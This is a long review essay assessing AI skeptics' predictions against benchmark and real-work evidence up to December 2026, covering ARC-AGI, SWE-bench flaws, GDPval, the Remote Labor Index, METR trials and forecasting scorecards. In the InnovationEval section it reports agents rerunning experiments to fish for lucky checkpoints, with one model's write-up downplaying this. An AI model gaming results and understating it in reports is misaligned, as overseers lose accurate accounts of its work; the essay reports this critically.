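The main evidence against Chollet is that the successful systems (o3, GPT-6 Astra and Frieder's system) are all language models with further training or software added. He had regarded language models as a detour from the path to general intelligence. Their scale also mattered. Chollet's own foundation concluded that AI reasoning works only where the underlying model already knows enough about a subject. Models get that knowledge largely from pretraining, which he thought had stalled.

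Systems without a large language model are cheap to run but have not come close to the top scores. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Case and Danger's program, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces a task's examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combining it with the winning neural system of 2025 raised the score to 31.53%, so explicit search can improve a neural network's results.

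By 2026 the two approaches had partly merged. One weakness Chollet had listed in o3 was that its "programs" were sentences, which it could not run to check whether they worked. Frieder's system and Zeng and colleagues' harness both use a language model to write real programs, then run them. Chollet correctly predicted that larger language models would not solve these puzzles without adapting during the test, but the suggestion that language models were the wrong foundation no longer holds.

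### After saturation

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before AI beat the test, that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived. That position is reasonable, since a system can master small games with fixed rules and still fail elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's results on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* show that some tasks in 2026 were still easy for people and hard for AI, so by ARC Prize's standard AGI had not arrived.

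But each new ARC-AGI test has taken less time to beat. AI systems needed five years to pass 85% on the first, at most 15 months on the second, and just over five months on the third. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what the organizers call the invention gap, meaning the ability to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

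## Studies of real work after 2024

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not settle the transfer claim that high scores will not carry over to useful work. Before 2025, critics supported this claim mainly by pointing to what tests left out. Since then, researchers have shown AI-written code to the people who maintain the software, paid professionals to grade AI systems' work, timed programmers with and without AI, and counted the programs that developers release.

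### Old bug fixes as a test

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became the standard measure of AI programming. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change works without breaking anything else.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one flaw that lowered scores and another that raised them.

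The tests rejected many correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. For one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. If those 82 problems were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, and all the others were sound, a model without such knowledge could score at most about 84%.

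But models had already learned details of some problems in training, because the original fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the problems, and all three reproduced details of the descriptions or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number.

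OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real programming. The evidence is a good reason to abandon the benchmark, but it does not show how much of the models' scores came from memorization. A model may recite a few fixes when questioned persistently and still solve most problems by working them out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. One review found 200 broken tasks, leaving 531 sound ones, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. The review found only about 30 tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Models must therefore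 also have passed tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing well or remembering the original code.

Such faults are common. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

Passing the tests is also easier than writing code that a project would accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four programmers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed code changes, without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had once accepted, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model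 with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study is strong evidence that a benchmark score of 60% did not mean a model could resolve 60% of a project's bugs. It does not show whether using the models would have saved the maintainers time.

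### Picking the best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Users write their own questions, which change constantly, so memorized answers are less useful than on a fixed test. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

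Choosing the highest score inflates it even if the votes are honest. If 27 versions are equally good and random error gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so the company may also have picked a better model. Only a fresh round of votes on the chosen version could separate the two effects.

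The paper also found that a few large companies received much more of the site's user data than other developers. It estimated that training on such data could improve results on similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. The site's operators disputed several of the findings. The paper supports the claim that rankings were unfair, but it cannot show how much each company gained. The votes also cannot show whether an answer was useful to the person who asked.

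### Office tasks in GDPval

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure economically valuable work directly. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and call for finished products such as reports, slides and spreadsheets. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own past work. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Any two experts agreed on which was better 71% of the time.

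The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

These percentages do not translate directly into time saved, because someone has to check the model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time per task as

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, w is the probability that the result is good enough, and H is the time an expert needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39.0%. The total is therefore

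4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as before. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

With the same working and review times, a model with an 80% win rate would make the expert about twice as fast, and a perfect model would make the expert about 3.6 times as fast. Any further gains would have to come from quicker checking. The calculation assumes that an expert who dislikes the result starts from scratch, though many would repair it instead. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic results, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Experts put roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing results in this category.

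GDPval's prompts supply everything the worker needs to know. When the researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The tasks also exclude conversations with colleagues and knowledge that people rarely write down. A high score therefore can't show that a model could do the whole job.

### Whole freelance projects

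In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave a much lower estimate of AI's abilities. It uses 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, input files and the work a professional delivered. Three evaluators vote on whether the AI system's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

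The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). The original freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, out of almost $144,000 for the whole set. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupted files in 17.6%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly everything, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The kinds of failure are more convincing evidence, since no client would accept a corrupted file.

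By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may have come from a better harness, which gave the models over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized each draft. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports 41.3% (99 of the 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

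An automated grader would have made progress look even faster. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it to match human judgments of earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Someone who opened GPT-5.5's files for a bathroom design could see that the attractive picture came from an image generator and that the 3D model was crude. The automated grader often did not make such checks, although it still ranked the models roughly correctly.

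### Why the two scores differ so much

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap in its scores.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human time (median) | 5 hours, for the 220 tasks | 11.5 hours |
| Kinds of work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and other office work | Design, 3D models, video, audio, architecture, data analysis |
| Human judgment | Which result is better? | Is it as good, and would a client accept it? |
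| GPT-5's score in 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best score in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The evidence only weakly supports project length as an explanation. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index their success did not fall as the human working time rose. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some work that would take a person hours.

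The kind of work tested probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier tests concentrated on writing, research and software, where models were already fairly good, and they deliberately included other work. A model can write a report entirely in text, but to check a building design or a game it has to operate visual software and notice what looks wrong, which early systems did badly. GDPval draws on mostly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages, so it includes more of the office work that suits language models.

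Neither collection is a fair sample of all paid work. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and projects that require talking to the client, and GDPval also leaves out communication. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply full automation of a profession. The low early scores on the Remote Labor Index were good evidence against extrapolating from exams to jobs but gave little indication of how long the gap between the two would last.

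### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 to find out whether AI saves time. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the editor Cursor with Claude models.

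The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. They had predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut that time by 20%.

The slowdown surprised METR, partly because leading models could already solve 40–52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The later finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions may partly explain it. Fixing flawed code can take longer than writing it from scratch, especially for someone who already knows what to write.

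Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause and effect than a survey, and the mistaken impressions are a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings. But the trial covered only 16 people, all experts on their own code, using tools that soon became outdated. The uncertainty range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. The trial could not show how AI affects beginners, work on unfamiliar code, or work that nobody would attempt without AI.

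METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the estimated time savings unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they were unwilling to do without it.

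Withholding tasks from a trial can hide a benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the programmer withholds those four, the trial will show no saving. The follow-up therefore suggests that the 2025 slowdown did not last, but it does not give a dependable figure for the speedup.

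### From more code to more software

Companies' records cover far more people than trials can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that AI merely produced more faulty code. However, the order gave developers a reason to divide their work into smaller pull requests, and a change can go unreversed without being useful. The records also cannot show what would have happened if the firm had issued the same order without AI.

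Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

These figures are compatible if writing code is only part of making software. Let s be the share of the total time that goes into coding, and suppose AI makes coding k times as fast but changes nothing else. Output then grows by a factor of

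G = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

A rise of 180% means k is 2.8. For G to be 1.3, s has to be about 0.36. In the invented example below, a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and shipping it.

| Hours per release | Without AI | Coding 2.8 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 36 | 12.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
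| Everything else | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 76.9 | 67.6 | 64 |
| Rise in releases | | 30% | 48% | 56% |

Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. If the team had to spend ten more hours checking AI-written code, the 30% gain would fall to about 15%. Review time limits the savings in GDPval in the same way.

The example does not prove that this is what happened. The 180% figure is the top of a range, and activity may have risen partly because programmers saved their work in smaller pieces. More releases may also not lead to more downloads, because people already have enough apps or never hear about the new ones. Counts of releases and downloads don't measure quality, and they leave out software that companies build for their own use.

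### Research with the answer hidden

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can do a whole piece of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Human researchers had recently published a successful method, but neither model had seen the paper or had access to the internet.

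Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, but it slowed training down. After adjusting for that and excluding gains outside the task's scope, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Both models reran almost identical experiments until random variation produced better numbers. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. A company using such an agent would have to check its results carefully, which would take back some of the time saved.

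Newer models had probably trained on the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without mentioning it, so the result is poor evidence of invention. Astra still fell short of the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea was difficult, not just finding one.

Other studies had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. They handled dead ends badly and misjudged what was good enough to publish. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that agents produced for AI research tasks and found that only three were novel.

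None of this shows how far the agents were behind a typical researcher. Most human research also recombines known methods, and InnovationEval compares the models with one published success. An ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have discovered nothing. A fair comparison would give the problem to several people who had not read the paper. One problem also cannot represent all AI research. Owen and Bye say that recent models did far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

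### Missing abilities or slow organizations

Skeptics were right that high benchmark scores overstated how well AI systems would perform at real work. The stronger version of the transfer claim, that benchmark progress would produce little useful work, no longer holds. AI systems now complete many freelance projects to a professional standard, and developers release more software with AI help. The reason practical gains are smaller than gains in test scores is still disputed.

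One explanation is that models lack abilities that most tests don't measure, such as finding missing information, noticing their own mistakes and judging what is worth doing. InnovationEval supports this explanation, because the agents failed even though no managers or customers slowed them down. So does Epoch AI's test on 11 tasks from its own office, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65% of the available marks in October 2026. In a repeat of the test with newer models, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These are a few tasks from one employer, which also set the standard, so the results may not apply to other offices.

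The other explanation is that models are already useful enough to change much more work, but organizations adapt slowly. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change. The software figures fit this explanation, since faster coding helps little until a company also changes how it reviews and ships programs. But they also fit the first explanation, since reviewing may still take a long time because models cannot yet do it reliably.

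In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One plausible reason for such a gap is that a program can check a proof or run a test suite, so a model can practice millions of times and learn from each result. It is harder to check whether a research question was worth asking.

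Those who think the gap is closing can point to the Remote Labor Index. Its evaluators judge designs and videos by eye, and the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also improving fast and becoming harder to measure. These findings are good evidence against the view that progress is confined to tasks with automatic checks. They do not refute Kapoor and colleagues, because performance on such tasks may be rising faster still. The index's freelance projects also come with a brief that says what the client wants, while researchers often have to decide what to look for.

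Comparing companies could help show whether slow adaptation or missing abilities is the main obstacle. If it is slow adaptation, companies that reorganize around AI should pull well ahead of others using the same models. If it is missing abilities, a better model should raise output even at companies that change nothing else. The firm that He and colleagues studied shows that a determined employer can double its pull requests, but a useful comparison would have to measure finished products and whether customers wanted them.

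## Dated predictions and bets

It may take years to learn whether slow organizations or missing abilities limit AI's usefulness more. Some skeptics' claims are easier to judge because they specify a task, a system or a date that has since arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made many such claims and regularly grades them himself.

### Frogs, juice and a wall

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. For example, when two of six frogs left a log and three joined, GPT-2 put the new total at seventeen. Marcus took such failures as a sign that it was time "to consider investing in different approaches". GPT-3 came out four months later and could answer most of the questions.

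That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had helped design the Winograd Schema Challenge, published a new list of problems. In one, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." They concluded that more data makes a model more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". In 2023 GPT-4 could handle most of these problems too.

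Davis and Marcus's full list had 157 examples, of which they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They warned that these totals were essentially meaningless, partly because they had kept no record of the problems they used in preliminary tests. The list could therefore show that GPT-3 made a certain kind of mistake, but not how often.

The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in 2022 that the flaws Marcus listed kept disappearing in new models. His post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply, which granted that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" but said there was no reason to think the underlying problem had changed. Marcus may be right, but if correct answers to the old questions tell us little about the underlying problem, the wrong answers were not strong evidence of it either.

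In his best-known essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published on March 10, 2022, Marcus argued that making models larger was starting to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Less than four weeks later, Google announced PaLM, which was larger than GPT-3 and did much better on reasoning tests. Later reasoning models, which are also deep neural networks, solved Olympiad problems. These results contradict the essay if Marcus meant that deep learning had nearly stopped improving at reasoning, but he was right that size alone would not make models truthful.

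In a review at the turn of 2025, Marcus described his 2022 prediction more narrowly, as a claim that "pure scaling of LLMs would eventually start to run out". He thought comments from industry insiders that November and December had confirmed it. This version remains unresolved because developers have changed their training methods while enlarging their models, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two effects.

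### An object on a moving table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a model trained on text, even "your GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text in the world explains this. His reasoning is similar to Bender and Koller's octopus argument, but anyone can test his prediction on a model.

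LeCun's claim that text could not teach a model this fact has not held up. GPT-3.5, a text-only model released later that year, could answer the question. A correct answer to the original wording is weak evidence, since LeCun's remark had itself added an explanation to the web. But current chatbots also handle variations, such as a cup on a tray that someone carries into another room.

LeCun's broader view, that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, has been neither confirmed nor refuted. GPT-6 Astra's low score on the at-a-glance questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is some evidence for it, although the model learned from images as well as text.

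### Seven predictions about GPT-4

Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4 in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022. OpenAI released the model the following March.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 will make "shake-your-head stupid errors" that are hard to foresee | Borne out |
| Its reasoning will be unreliable, particularly in longer and more complex scenarios | Borne out |
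| Fluent hallucinations will be common and easy to induce | Borne out |
| Other programs will not be able to use its output reliably | Borne out at first, then overtaken |
| It will not be AGI, and without aids it will not beat Meta's Cicero at the board game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or guide a versatile robot | Borne out on AGI; few people tried the rest |
| Alignment, or making AI do what people want, will remain unsolved | Borne out |
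| Trustworthy AGI will come from more structured systems, with built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning | Unresolved |

The prediction about other programs was the most useful to anyone building a product, but it did not hold for long. In June 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 a way to request actions from other software in a set format. In August 2024 it guaranteed that newer models would follow the format. AI agents now operate professional software for hours at a time.

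Most of the other predictions were correct but easy to satisfy, because Marcus did not say how many mistakes would count as "significant" or how common hallucinations had to be. A model that made a tenth as many errors as GPT-3 could still have satisfied several of them. Marcus did expect some progress, and had also predicted that GPT-4 would solve many items from earlier benchmarks.

Marcus later reissued the essay almost word for word with "GPT-4" changed to "GPT-5", adding, "I was right on the money then." Readers can use predictions that fit two successive models equally well to identify lasting faults, but not to judge how much the newer model has improved.

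### Chollet on a lost decade

In June 2024, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like five to 10 years". He blamed the company for ending the open publication of leading research and drawing attention and talent to language models, which he did not think would lead to AGI.

Language models later beat Chollet's own ARC-AGI tests, which is good evidence against his off-ramp claim. Nobody can directly check his estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay, since it compares actual history with one in which researchers worked on something else. He could still be right that a different approach would have been faster, but the delay now looks much less likely than it did in 2024.

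### A fox wearing lipstick

In June 2022 Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon learn composition, or giving each object in a picture the right features and position. Generators at the time often mixed these up. For instance, a model asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

Under the terms of the bet, the best model available on June 1, 2025 would get five prompts and produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image matched the prompt in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the independent writer Gwern would decide.

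That September, Alexander declared victory in a post called "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months", using pictures from Google's Imagen. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Readers objected that some of the pictures did not match every detail, and Alexander withdrew the claim. GPT-4o's image generator satisfied all five prompts shortly before the deadline, so Alexander won the bet.

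Alexander titled the original post "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", but the bet was only about whether a system would succeed. The result does not establish that size was the reason, since GPT-4o's generator worked differently from the leading systems of 2022.

Alexander also made easier forecasts. In one, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *GPT-4*, he gave a 97% chance that before 2030 someone would release a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better. He declined to bet that GPT-4 would be perfect.

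### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus made his most ambitious wager on December 30, 2024, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each has also promised to donate the same amount to a charity of his own choice if he wins.

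Brundage is risking ten times as much, so at these odds he would break even only if his chance of winning were

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%.

If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, AI would need about an 89% chance of completing each one to have a 91% chance of completing eight. The tasks are not independent, because one very capable system might complete many of them. The two men added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not any doubt on Marcus's part.

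A panel chosen by mutual agreement will decide, but the terms do not name its members. The judges can consider whether AI could do a task at a modest cost, even if nobody has had a reason to try. The suggested limit is $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks per task. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten entirely separate systems would not count.

Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, two require an expert, and four require the most capable people in the world. AI can therefore win only by succeeding at two or more of the last four: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

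Davis originally framed the proof task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on theorems already in formal libraries, or that need only a little further reading. Success would mean converting 20 papers out of 20.

### Where the ten tasks stand

As of December 2026, no panel had published a ruling on any of the tasks. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor informally judged that AI could "perhaps" pass a reading comprehension task by the end of 2025, but not four of the ten tasks. The assessments below are also informal.

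| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Likely standing, without a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, including its jokes and plot twists | GPT-6 Astra was still far below people on quick judgments about pictures and videos | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Taylor thought AI could perhaps do this in 2025 | Plausible |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventions | Models still invent facts | Unclear |
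| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's small games, but GPT-5.6 Sol got worse at NetHack with practice | Partly shown |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Bar exam scores, which are a poor substitute | Unclear |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents do large jobs, but maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing fixes from 2025 or earlier models | Not shown |
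| Write a Pulitzer-caliber book | No comparable judgment | Not shown |
| Write an Oscar-caliber screenplay | No comparable judgment | Not shown |
| Make a Nobel-caliber discovery | The Navier–Stokes solution | Arguable |
| Convert published proofs for computer checking | AI has produced computer-checked proofs of its own, but nobody has reported the 20-paper test | Close |

The Navier–Stokes result shows how much the judges will have to decide. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so they would need to choose an equivalent. They would also need to consider whether Buckmaster's work influenced the proof, since the bet requires "little or no human involvement". The agents worked for about 880,000 agent-hours, so the computation would have met the suggested cost limit only at less than about $1.14 per agent-hour.

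Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on September 2 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution six days later, and GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 that same month, so his count came before the best evidence on three of the tasks. It was defensible if "solved" meant meeting the bet's full standard, but anyone repeating it now would have to explain why the new results do not qualify. By November, Marcus (2026) was writing mainly about markets in *Marcus on AI*, where he suggested that the generative AI bubble might finally have popped.

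Brundage still has a year, but he wins only if AI completes eight of the tasks, and several of them have no accepted test. A panel could easily find AI far more capable than in 2024 and still award the bet to Marcus.

### Sixteen out of seventeen

Around the start of 2025, Marcus published a list of predictions for the year, sorted by confidence. A year later, he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct, but didn't say in that summary which one had failed. By his count, 94% were correct, so he was well calibrated if "high confidence" meant about that.

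Predictions can be well calibrated without telling readers much. Marcus made a testable prediction that no system would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks in 2025, and Taylor independently judged it correct. But Marcus's list also included predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue and that power consumption would rise. In three separate entries, he predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would "continue to haunt generative AI", though a single weakness could make all three true.

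An invented forecaster who makes 20 predictions shows how much the hit rate depends on such choices.

| Invented predictions | Number | Correct on a generous reading | Correct on a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something already happening will continue | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A vague claim, such as "agents will be far from reliable" | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AI will fail at a named task by a set date | 4 | 1 | 1 |
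| **Hit rate, all equal** | 20 | 85% | 70% |
| **Hit rate, named tasks worth five times as much** | | 58% | 50% |
| **Hit rate, without the easy predictions** | 8 | 63% | 25% |

The same record can therefore look excellent or poor, depending on the row. For someone who wants to know whether AI will soon do a particular job, the relevant row is the one about named tasks, where this forecaster was right once in four attempts.

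A list also leaves out predictions that a person makes elsewhere. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success at unsolved mathematics problems. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). This may be Marcus's clearest error of the year, but it was not among the seventeen.

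In his review of 2024, Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round. He also said he had overstated how much disillusionment the year would bring.

### A dataset of 2,218 claims

In March 2026, davegoldblatt published a much larger scorecard, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. It scored 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts since May 2022, using the evidence as of March 2. davegoldblatt found that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best on specific technical criticisms. The dataset is on GitHub as "marcus-claims-dataset".

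Language models extracted and scored the claims, and no person verified the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion copied by Frontpage, the dataset's creator says that Claude produced the main scores using its own judgment, without a published table of evidence. A more conservative check with ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' documentation. The two models' results agreed on major topics, such as security flaws, but differed on harder cases.

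Using language models to judge claims about language models is circular, as davegoldblatt acknowledges. If both models had learned the same mistake from similar training data, comparing their judgments would not expose it. Company documents are also an odd source for judging criticism of those companies. Since the dataset is public, a researcher could have people grade a random sample of a few hundred claims to see how far to trust the rest.

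Better grading would not settle how much each claim should count. Someone who repeats a correct point about hallucinations in 50 posts may get credit for it 50 times. Participants in the discussion also complained that Marcus attaches undisputed claims, such as that language models make mistakes, to grand predictions of collapse. One suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less if he used it to support a false conclusion. This would be a good test of Marcus's larger argument, though graders would have to agree on which claims supported which.

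Self-scoring can be far less reliable than this. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Dan Luu recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed 86% accuracy for his predictions, but Luu rechecked them and found 7%. Luu also finds that the writer Ed Zitron's checkable predictions about AI and technology companies were mostly wrong. For example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew 22% that year, 22% the next, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu did not try to catalog everything Zitron had said, so this is not a hit rate, but it shows how different two prominent skeptics' records can be.

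### How other forecasters did

Skeptics' mistakes are weak evidence of poor judgment unless others' predictions were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
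|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
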